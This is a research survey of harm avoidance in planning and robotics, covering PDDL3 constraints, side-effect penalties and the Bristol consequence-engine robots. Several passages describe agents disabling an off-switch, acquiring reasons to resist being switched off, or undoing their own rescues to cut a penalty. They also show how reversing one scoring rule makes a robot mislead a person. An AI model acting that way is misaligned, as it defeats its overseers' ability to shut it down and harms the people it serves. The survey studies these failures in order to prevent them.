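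Dont-disturb constraints are always consistent because doing nothing satisfies them. Adding a duty to prevent harm removes that guarantee, because if two people are about to hurt themselves in different rooms, the agent may breach its duty whatever it does. The extension also contradicts the assumption that only the agent changes the world, so the planner would need a model of what Sam is likely to do. Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, later simulated an accident-prone human alongside a robot bound by the law to expose such problems.

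### Current planners with constraints

Planners now usually take such constraints in PDDL3, a version of the standard Planning Domain Definition Language that can restrict the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. An "always" constraint requires a condition to hold in every state. For example, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use one in *SafeGen-LLM* to forbid any block from resting on a fragile block.

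In *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025) describe a way of enforcing these constraints that closely resembles evading. Before planning starts, a program regresses each "always" condition through each action and adds the result to the action's preconditions. The calculation follows the pattern of Reiter's successor state axioms. If the condition is that paper.tex is on tape or still a file, regressing it through rm leaves only "paper.tex is on tape". That becomes a precondition of rm, so an ordinary planner can then delete paper.tex only if it is on tape.

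An "always" constraint is stricter than dont-disturb because the program rejects the problem as unsolvable if the condition is already false at the start. A robot that must always keep the floor clear could not plan anything in a room with a toy on the floor. Under dont-disturb, it would only have to avoid adding to the clutter.

The pothole robot needed a constraint like PDDL3's "sometime-after", which can require that whenever the steamroller is on the highway, it is off the highway in some later state. This permits the repair but rules out any plan that ends with the steamroller still there. Unlike restore, it applies even when it conflicts with the order.

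Adding more constraints takes little time. In *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), which builds constraints into planning for robot tasks and movements, each one added roughly 30 to 80 milliseconds of preparation, so a hundred would take three to eight seconds. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues went beyond testing single steps in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022). Their planner learns during its search which states necessarily lead to a forbidden condition, so it can abandon a line of planning before any step in it breaks the rule.

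### Language models as authors of plans and action descriptions

Some recent systems have a language model write the plan. Fan and colleagues trained one on plans that a separate program had checked against the constraints, and *SLoSa* (2026) describes a compact model for the same purpose. A language model can write a sequence of actions without working through the states in between, so a guarantee still has to come from an external check. That check relies on the same action descriptions as Weld and Etzioni's test, and it would approve moving the table with the vase on it.

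Language models might instead write the descriptions. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, gave four reasoning models a planning problem in plain English and had them either plan directly or translate it into a formal language for a conventional solver. Adding a one-sentence constraint roughly halved their performance. PDDL3's constraint syntax also cannot express some of the constraints, such as "if you move the red block, you must move the yellow block immediately after".

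In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a model write down dangers as conditional effects, the form that a planner can confront. For instance, putting a knife on a table counts as dangerous when a child is nearby. The model drew on household tasks, hospital injury records and a database of social norms. Of its 33,728 task descriptions, 46% failed an automatic check, even after up to five rounds of correction. Human reviewers rejected 32.6% of the rest, leaving about 36% of the original descriptions. Some of the reviewers' rejections were for implausible settings rather than missing or mistaken dangers, but a robot could not yet run this process unsupervised in a new home.

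Zhang and colleagues then gave 23 models the tasks with the danger conditions removed. The tasks still included the fact that a child was near the table, but the models had to infer why that mattered. On 1,044 tasks chosen for their difficulty, Gemini 3 Pro almost always found a plan that achieved the goal, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Conventional planning software had found safe plans for all of these tasks because it was given the danger conditions. Such software can routinely avoid a danger once someone has written it into the action's description, as Weld and Etzioni's planner did in 1994.

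A robot could also fill in missing effects as it works. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose effects that the robot's model lacks, such as which light a button turns on. The robot treats most of these as guesses and plans steps to test them. But the language model proposes only what the robot needs to reach its goal. A robot whose goal is to have the table by the window already knows how to move it there, so it would not check whether anything might fall off. To find that out, the robot would also have to start from its constraints and work out which of its actions could break each one.

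## Side-effect penalties: comparing an action's future with the future of doing nothing

Weld and Etzioni's planner protects a vase only if a designer has written down that the vase must stay intact. A home would need thousands of such conditions, and any designer will forget some. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, have tried to avoid needing such a list. They penalize the agent for making the world differ in any way from how it would otherwise have been.

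Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state used for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages side effects but doesn't forbid them. An agent crossing a room will take a slightly longer route to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it would reduce the agent's total reward more than the extra steps do. An agent told to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

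### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s′ₜ = s₀. It works as long as only the agent changes the world. But suppose a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a hungry customer. If the customer eats it, the world will no longer match the starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

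The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in at time t if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent incurs a penalty at every step for as long as the vase is whole. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, a behaviour known as offsetting.

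Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, removed that incentive with the stepwise inaction baseline. It supposes that the agent did nothing in its latest step only:

s′ₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, ∅)

The symbol ∅ stands for the "no-op", the action of doing nothing. The agent now receives a penalty for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, and receives none for standing still afterwards.

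### Measures of deviation

One way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get to the baseline state from the current one. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never reach y. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). Its weakness is that it gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

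Relative reachability instead averages, over all states s in the set S, how much harder each has become to reach:

d = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Breaking a hundred vases puts many more states out of reach than breaking one. Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions:

d = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)|

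Vᵣ(s) is the most reward of kind r that the agent could collect starting from state s. These rewards need not describe anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five rewards were enough in their small test rooms, apparently because an action that ruins one goal tends to affect many others.

Taking the absolute value penalizes gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can also discourage the agent from making improvements.

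Both measures can detect more than breakage. When the care robot vacuums instead of saving its battery charge, the states in which the medicine arrives on time become unreachable. Relative reachability counts this as a loss, but gives those states no more weight than any others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but that would bring back some of the work of writing a list.

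### A vase that breaks five steps later

Suppose a robot holding a vase sets it on a moving belt, and five steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. For simplicity, let the penalty be B, the number of broken objects, minus the number in the stepwise baseline.

| Steps after the vase is on the belt | 0 to 4 | 5 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Broken objects in the actual state | 0 | 1 |
| Broken objects in the stepwise baseline | 0 | 1 |
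| Penalty | 0 | 0 |

When the robot sets the vase down, the vase is whole whether the robot acts or not. From then on the robot stands still, so the actual state and the baseline are identical. When the vase later breaks, it breaks in the baseline too, so the robot receives no penalty for it.

The remedy is to simulate inaction twice, once from the state after the action and once from the state after the no-op. In the first rollout, the vase breaks at step 5. In the second, the robot is still holding it. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, so a comparison four steps ahead would find no difference and one nine steps ahead would find a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step, with weights that shrink over time. With broken objects as the measure, their formula becomes:

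penalty = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ [B(sₜ₊ₖ) − B(s′ₜ₊ₖ)]

The sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and both rollouts consist only of no-ops. The bracket is 0 up to k = 4 and 1 from k = 5, so the penalty is γ⁵, or about 0.95 if γ = 0.99. If the vase took 100 steps to fall, the penalty would be about 0.37, because the discount factor gradually reduces the penalty for later damage. The robot still needs a world model that includes the belt, since otherwise the vase would stay whole in both rollouts.

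More accurate prediction can also make the penalty less useful. In an environment that is very sensitive to small disturbances, almost any action leads to a different future from inaction. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent that predicts these differences in detail may stop acting altogether. Lowering β gets the agent to act again, but may also allow real harms. Counting only broken objects avoids much of this problem, but then someone has to decide that only broken objects matter.

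### The gridworld experiments of 2018 to 2020

The early tests took place in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few squares. Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with each measure in three rooms and ran every combination 20 times. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi away from the customer. With inaction from the start, the agent rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt under most versions of the penalty. In the third room, a box blocked the way, and the shortest route pushed it into a corner where the agent could not get it out again. Unreachability failed there with every baseline because moving the box at all already earned the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three rooms when combined with the stepwise baseline and rollouts.

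Turner and colleagues tested their method in five rooms, removing one design choice at a time:

| Room | Behaviour to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | No penalty |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person | No penalty |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch before it ends the run | No penalty; no rollouts; starting-state baseline; penalty for losses only; relative reachability |
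| Offset | Rescuing a vase and putting it back on the belt | Inaction from the start; relative reachability |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Starting-state baseline |

The full method passed all five tests. Correction shows most clearly why rollouts matter. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step that the agent stays switched on. Without a rollout, disabling the off-switch now seems to gain only one step, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable it at the next step. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is then 1 point. With a rollout, which compares disabling the switch with actually being shut down, the penalty would be 250 points.

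Relative reachability's two failures are weak evidence against the measure itself, because Turner and colleagues tested a version that used inaction from the start as its baseline and penalized only losses. They expected it to pass all five rooms with their own design choices.

These results show which incentives each design creates, but the agents had advantages that a household robot would lack. They had perfect models for predicting what would happen if they did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β for each room using a hidden score of how well the agent really behaved, which a designer can compute only if the harms are already known. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) used a more practical rule, setting β to the highest value at which the agent could still do its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman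 and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight of a similar penalty automatically, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a safe one. Because the weight rises only after something has gone wrong, this method is hardly suitable for harms as serious as a house fire.

The 2020 method was also hard to scale. It rewards an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, which in deterministic worlds creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The exact version caused no side effects where it could run, but it ran out of memory in a room with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation ran there and caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the penalty.

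### The stove that the robot would have turned off

An inaction rollout assumes that the robot does nothing after its action. If the robot has just lit a stove, the rollout may end in a fire, even though the robot would have turned the stove off.

Suppose an unattended pan catches fire 20 steps after the robot lights the stove, and the robot plans to have the stove off after 10. With γ = 0.99 and burnt pans counted as broken objects, the penalties are:

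| Baseline | Lights it, then turns it off | Lights it and leaves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting only added damage | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting any difference | 1.72 | 0.82 |
| Inaction from the start | 0 | 1 at every step after the fire starts |

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the future fire when it lights the stove. After that, the fire is part of what happens if the robot does nothing, so leaving the stove on adds no penalty. If the penalty also counts improvements, the robot is penalized again for preventing the fire. A high β would stop it from cooking, while a low β would let it cook but then give it no reason to turn the stove off.

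Krakovna and colleagues made the same objection in 2020. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. They therefore recommended returning to a baseline of inaction from the start, under which the agent avoids the penalty by closing the door. Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint would also handle the stove case correctly, because it checks the condition only after the last action.

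But if the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent again has a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues distinguish this from closing the door, which undoes only a means to the task, whereas returning the vase undoes the point of the task. A formula that compares states can't capture this difference. Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding every state in which the task remains done, so that putting the vase back loses reward. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward could outweigh harms that occur after the task is complete, that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent rewarded for as long as the task stays done has a reason to resist being switched off.

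Another problem is that if the robot's task ends at step 15, the total penalty won't include the stove fire at step 20. The designer therefore also has to simulate what happens if the robot does nothing from the final state onward.

Another reply is to change the policy that the rollout simulates. Lindner and colleagues call for new rollout policies, and the obvious candidate is the robot's own policy. If the simulated robot turns the stove off, lighting it adds no penalty, and if it tends to forget, the penalty includes the fire. But a learning robot's policy keeps changing, partly in response to the penalty, so the penalty for the same action would change too. Evaluating a complete plan avoids this problem, provided the robot carries the plan out.

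There is still some reason to simulate inaction, because robots do lose power halfway through a task. But the rollout treats the power loss as certain. If a robot failed once in every 1,000 times it cooked, and each failure led to a fire, lighting the stove would cause 0.001 fires on average, while the penalty is calculated as if it caused 0.82.

### Harm that comes only from later steps

Inaction rollouts can also make a first step look safer than it is. With the metal knife in the microwave, the penalty comes only when the robot switches the microwave on. An agent that maximises its total reward over the task can take this penalty into account from the start, but a robot that uses the comparison only to approve its next action gets no warning until the last step, just as with the one-step check.

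The penalty may give no warning when doing nothing has become dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it gets no penalty, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. A baseline of following the road would fix this, but it works only for driving. Lindner and colleagues regard finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem that must be solved before such penalties can be used for them.

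### Duties to help, and recent work on robots

Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for doing nothing is always zero, so the penalty can't represent a duty to prevent harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging performance.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a stepwise side-effect penalty in a gridworld where a person is trapped in a vat and the agent can free them only by smashing it. In the simplest room, agents with a task reward and the penalty left 99.7% of the vats intact and rescued the person in 0.3% of episodes. Adding a separate reward based on the trapped person's situation raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. In a harder room, where the agent could spare an empty vat by taking a detour to the rescue,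 the penalty made little difference, since agents kept 52% of the vats intact with it and 56% without it.

Recent work on robots has borrowed parts of the approach. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a simulated robot that learns its penalty by asking people to approve, correct or rank its actions. It can learn, for example, that breaking a vase on a hard floor is worse than breaking one on a carpet. But the paper defines side effects as immediate, which excludes delayed effects like the one in the example of the vase on the conveyor belt.

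*SafeStage* (2026), a test for robots that handle objects, covers some delayed effects. It measures whether the robot has displaced protected objects nearby and whether anything is still moving after the robot seems to have reached its goal. This can reveal a cup that is rolling towards the edge of a table, but only after the robot has let go of it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have likewise studied the side effects of language-model agents mostly at the evaluation stage.

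*WhatIf* (2026) is closer to the original idea of comparing futures before acting. Its world model for robot arms infers hidden physical properties of the scene, then predicts the result of each candidate action in that scene. Because the scene is the same in every prediction, differences between the predictions come from the actions. The planner also bounds the probability of harm, unlike the gridworld penalties. A robot could include "do nothing" among the candidates and compare whole plans, so that lighting the stove and turning it off again counts as one option.

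## The Bristol robots: simulating the next action before taking it

Before each decision, the robots that Alan Winfield and colleagues built at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory simulate how each action they could take next would affect themselves and others. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the component that does this a consequence engine. The robots test standing still as one of these actions, whereas a stepwise side-effect penalty never counts against doing nothing.

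### How the engine works

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which could drive the robot on its own. At the start of each cycle, a tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and everything moving around it, and the engine sets up its simulator to match. It then simulates each candidate action in turn. The simulator includes a copy of the robot's controller, so the simulated robot swerves around obstacles much as the real one would.

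An evaluator then scores how dangerous each outcome is for each individual, and a separate set of rules, the safety/ethical logic, uses the scores to determine which actions are acceptable. After testing every candidate, the engine passes the results to the controller, which selects an action. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) describes the engine as a governor that only rules actions out. But if it rules out all actions except one, it effectively chooses the action.

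In the 2014 experiments, the engine ran on a laptop and started afresh about every half second. Its simulator, an existing program called Stage, ran about 600 times faster than real time, which was enough to simulate about 30 actions for 10 seconds each:

0.5 s × 600 = 300 s = 30 actions × 10 s

The robot could travel at most a metre in 10 seconds, so this covered its immediate surroundings.

With an engine like this, M1 could have simulated "go straight" and checked whether the red tower was still standing, without a rule linking the action to the tower's fall. But the simulator would have to model falling objects. Stage is two-dimensional, so a tower in it could block M1 but not topple. Winfield and colleagues also programmed the surroundings into the simulator by hand, so their robot could not respond to changes in them.

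### A person walking towards a hole

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with the example of a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
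| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ and the lowest is 4, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person. A one-step check that bans collisions would forbid this action and allow the robot to stand still.

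If the person would fall in no matter what the robot did, all four of the person's scores would be 10 and the robot would keep itself safe. This fits Hutler and colleagues' view that a robot is responsible only for what is within its abilities.

In a later talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) describes the robot as choosing the action with the lowest combined score. Ahead right still has the lowest score under this rule, with 8 against 10 for each of the two actions that keep the robot safe. But if the collision would damage the robot badly enough to score 7 for it, the total for ahead right would be 11. The robot would then stand still and let the person fall, whereas under the 2014 rule it would still step in.

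The 2014 rule can also fail, because it sometimes allows the robot to drive into the hole. Suppose the person is standing safely to the right of the robot. Only "ahead right" would endanger them, so their scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because these scores differ, the rule allows any action that scores 0 for the person, even if it takes the robot into the hole. To avoid this, the robot also needs to compare its own scores for the remaining actions.

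### Rescuing one robot, then choosing between two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Robot A had the engine. Robot H stood in for the person and could not sense the hole but turned away from nearby obstacles.

On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When H headed for the hole, A left its route and cut in front of H, and H's obstacle avoidance then turned H away. This also worked in every run.

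The rescues relied on the simulation to predict danger, but the designers had also built in part of A's response. Instead of the four scores in the table, the real robot used potential functions, which give each possible destination a value. One function drew A towards its goal, and when the simulation predicted danger for H, a second, stronger one drew A towards H. Winfield and colleagues say the second function wasn't strictly necessary but made A react much faster.

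They then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In the 33 runs reported in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), A rescued neither robot in 14, one in 16 and both in 3. Winfield and colleagues had given A no rule for choosing between them, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. When A rescued one, it was often because small differences in starting time or position had made that robot's danger show up first.

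In videos of the failures, A sets off towards one robot, turns towards the other and reaches neither, although it had time to save one.

### What repeated re-deciding does to a rescue

The engine stores nothing from one cycle to the next. It simulates A continuing each action for 10 seconds, but A may abandon the action after half a second.

Suppose H and H2 are on opposite sides of A, which needs 4 seconds to cut off either one, and both will reach the hole in 5 seconds. If A heads for H for half a second and then turns back, it needs 4.5 seconds to cut off H2, which has 4.5 seconds left. A can then save H2 only if turning around takes no time.

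With perfect predictions, however, deciding again could not make A fail both rescues. If continuing towards H will save H, it will still do so half a second later, so A would switch only if it could still save H2. In the example, an accurate simulator would account for the time A needs to turn, so A would stay on course for H. The 14 double failures therefore suggest that A's predictions were slightly wrong, or that its scores rewarded something other than a completed rescue. Both are plausible because the simulator did not match the real robots exactly and the second potential function rewarded A for approaching a robot in danger.

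Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, reject sticking to the first decision as a remedy, calling it "just as bad". A robot that could never change its decision would continue towards H even if H had turned away by itself. A compromise would be to switch only when the new action is better than the current one by a clear margin.

The engine assumes that H will move in a straight line, which is only roughly true. But each cycle starts afresh from H's actual position, so the errors don't build up, and they shrink as A gets closer.

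### Crossing a busy corridor

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tested whether the engine could keep a robot out of other robots' way. The robot had to travel two metres along a corridor in which five others were moving about, while keeping at least 22 cm from each of them. The engine predicted how the others would turn away from the walls and from one another. For comparison, the same robot drove straight towards the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected an obstacle. The averages over 54 real runs of each kind were:

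| | Infrared sensors only | With the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

In 88 simulated runs of each kind, the share of time spent too close fell from 22.3% to 0.3%. The simulated robots did better because the engine made its predictions with the same simulator that ran their world.

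The comparison favours the engine because the engine received every robot's position from a motion-capture system. The simpler robot relied on infrared sensors that reach only a few centimetres, so it couldn't detect that another robot was within 22 cm. A fairer comparison would have used a robot that had the same position data and steered away from anything too close.

Blum and colleagues also found a reason not to look too far ahead. In a crowded corridor, almost any action eventually leads to a close encounter, so a robot with a very long horizon would find every action dangerous and stop moving. Their engine therefore adjusts the horizon for each action between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If a simulation finds danger, the engine shortens the horizon by 20% and immediately runs the simulation again. An action that leads to danger after 14 seconds can pass once the horizon drops to 12. That is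 reasonable in a corridor, where the robot will have many chances to turn before the danger arrives. But the same method would miss a pan that catches fire after ten minutes, or medicine due in half an hour.

The engine also simulates the robot continuing a single action, never a sequence of different ones. If the robot could switch actions once during each simulation, 30 actions would give 900 combinations, and a cycle would take 15 seconds instead of half a second at the speed of the 2014 system. Blum and colleagues regard this growth in combinations as an unsolved problem.

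The engine's model of others can also be too simple. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes five runs in which two robots approached each other head-on. Both robots had engines, but neither engine's model of the other robot included one. In four runs the robots passed smoothly. In the fifth, each engine predicted that the other robot would go straight, so both robots turned into the same space and dodged back and forth before getting past.

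### Humanoid robots and the simulation theory of cognition

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used the same approach with two NAO humanoid robots. They based it on a theory that thinking uses the same brain processes as acting and perceiving. When a person imagines reaching for a cup, for example, the imagined movement evokes the sight and feel of the cup, which prompts the next imagined movement.

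The Bristol robots carry out only part of this process. The simulated robot can stop or swerve in response to what it perceives, but it cannot choose a new action, so the chain of imagined actions ends after one. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that they designed their simulation around what the task required, because cognitive scientists do not yet know how the brain computes such simulations. The robots' success is therefore not evidence that people think this way.

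Their arena had two tables, one of them marked as dangerous. About once a second, robot A inferred from the direction of H's gaze which table H was heading for. It then simulated going to either table or to one of three points on H's path. If a robot would end up d metres from the dangerous table, its safety was:

I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Predicted safety was 0.5 at 25 cm from the danger and nearly 1 at 70 cm. If H's predicted safety was 0.75 or less, which put H within about 36 cm of the danger, the action's score was simply H's predicted safety. Otherwise the score depended on A's own safety and on whether A was following H's orders.

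Vanderelst and Winfield tested these priorities in four situations, with five runs of each:

| Situation | What A did |
|---|---|
| A is heading for the dangerous table | Went to the safe table instead |
| H orders A to go to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| H walks towards the dangerous table | Stopped H, then continued to its own goal |
| H walks towards danger after ordering A to the other table | Stopped H, then obeyed |

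A's model of H was correct because the experimenters had programmed H to fit it. H walked straight and stopped whenever A came within half a metre, while a real person might walk around the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield think the model of the human may be the hardest part to build.

People may also know about a danger and accept it. In some experiments Winfield describes, the robot calls out "danger!" and does not intervene if the other robot replies that it has understood. This would partly address Weld and Etzioni's worry that people would find a vigilant agent annoying.

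The humanoid acted on its best option only if that option beat the next best by at least 0.2, which reduced needless switching. But when two robots were in danger, it still turned from one to the other in three of five runs, and Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive". The threshold compares the two best options without favouring the action already under way, so the robot can still abandon a rescue it has started.

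### What the formal verification proved

Experiments cover only the situations someone tries. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system, to examine a rewritten version of the engine. This version first keeps the actions that are best for the humans, then chooses the one that is safest for the robot, which closes the gap in the 2014 rule.

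They placed the engine in a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two simulated humans, each with a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that neither human fell in after the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to them.

But it could not prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The first human never fell, but the second fell with a probability of 71.9%. This happened because the robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. Neither human was in detectable danger yet, so the engine's rules did not penalize a move that would later make a rescue impossible.

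Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without any particular surroundings. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only when it predicted the same result for every other action.

This proves that the rewritten engine applies its priorities correctly to the predictions it receives, but not that those predictions are true. It doesn't cover the program that drove the e-pucks, which scored actions differently. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that the engine can't detect when an action will leave the robot with only unethical options.

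### Follow-up work in 2026

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) builds a consequence engine into a robot arm's controller. It combines a learned estimate of ethical risk with symbolic checks, because purely rule-based simulation may adapt poorly to changing surroundings.

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, object that consequence engines judge only single actions or short plans, and so can miss small deviations that add up. Their filter changes the robot's intended command u₀ to the command u that minimises:

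‖u − u₀‖² + η · Ψ(x, u)

Here x is the robot's state, Ψ is the total severity of the command's norm violations, and η is the weight given to those violations. This version covers only the present step, but a longer one sums rewards and violations over a chosen horizon.

That version could penalise the move to the far corner if the horizon were long enough to include the human's fall. But like the side-effect penalties, it would only discourage violations, whereas the 2014 rule always gives the person priority. It might also not stop the hesitation, because Batzorig and colleagues suggest using it with model predictive control, which normally makes a new plan at every step.

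### The same engine can serve harmful ends

A robot that can predict what will hurt someone can also use that prediction to hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a game in which a humanoid standing in for a person had to choose one of two buttons. A robot assistant knew the right answer. It could do nothing, go to either button or point to either one. Its behaviour depended on a single line of code:

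| Score for each action | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| The person's predicted outcome | Points to the right button if the person is going wrong |
| The robot's own predicted outcome | Goes to the right button itself, sometimes blocking the person |
| Minus the person's predicted outcome | Points to the wrong button if the person is going right |

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest preventing users from changing the ethical rules, encrypting the rules, and having the robot verify them with a secure server. If verification failed, the robot would carry on without explicit ethics. They doubt these measures would stop determined hackers, and argue that regulation is also necessary. They conclude that, even with strong governance, the risk raises "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into robots, such as driverless cars, whose failures could endanger people.

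Leaving out the ethical rules would remove only part of this risk. The corridor robot has no duty to rescue anyone, but it uses the same kind of simulator to avoid collisions, and reversing its safety score would make it seek collisions. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that although any robot can be hacked, one whose behaviour depends on a few explicit rules is much easier to turn into a weapon. This is a good reason to protect the scoring rule especially well, but a weaker reason to give up prediction, since a robot without prediction would have let H drive into the hole every time.

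In mid-2025, Winfield said that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use and that there were unlikely to be any for some years.

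## Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel: judging a plan by what leaving out its steps would change

The Bristol robots judge each possible action separately, so they can miss a danger that takes two actions to create. Suppose a household robot has to clean the stairs and the playroom. It opens the gate at the top of the stairs, then calls a toddler out of the playroom into the hall. Neither action would hurt anyone by itself, but together they let the toddler wander through the open gate and fall down the stairs.

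Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, describe several ways to judge such a plan as a whole. The most important one asks whether the harm would still have happened if the robot had left out some of its steps. (This is Felix Lindner, not the Lindner who criticised side-effect penalties.)

### A model in which things happen by themselves

The model adds exogenous events to classical planning. The designer lists each event with the times at which it will happen if its conditions hold. In the stair-gate example, the toddler falls at time 3 if she is in the hall and the gate is open.

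| Time | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot opens the gate | Gate open, toddler in the playroom |
| 2 | The robot calls the toddler | Gate open, toddler in the hall |
| 3 | The robot does nothing and the event occurs | Toddler hurt |

The one-step check permits both actions because nobody is hurt at time 1 or time 2. If a plan ends before the last listed event, the model adds empty actions until that event is due. So if a robot stops work with a burner on, the evaluation of its plan still includes the fire, provided the designer listed it.

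The designer also gives every action and every fact a moral value, written u. In this example, an empty playroom is worth 1, a hurt toddler is worth −10, and everything else is worth 0, including the actions of opening the gate and calling. The value of a plan is the sum of the values of all facts in its final state, here 1 − 10 = −9.

### Six principles for whole plans

| Principle | A plan passes if | The stair-gate plan |
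|---|---|---|
| Deontological | None of its actions has a negative value | Passes |
| Utilitarian | No reachable final state has a higher value | Fails |
| Do-no-harm | Every harm in the final state would remain whichever steps the robot left out | Fails |
| Asimovian | No other plan would avoid any harm in the final state | Fails |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | No harm in the final state is a means to the goal | Passes |
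| Double effect | It meets five conditions, given below | Fails |

The deontological principle permits the plan because no act in it, judged separately, is wrong. The do-no-harm principle rules it out because the toddler would not have fallen if the robot had left the gate closed. Calling her into the kitchen instead would be permissible and would empty the playroom just as well.

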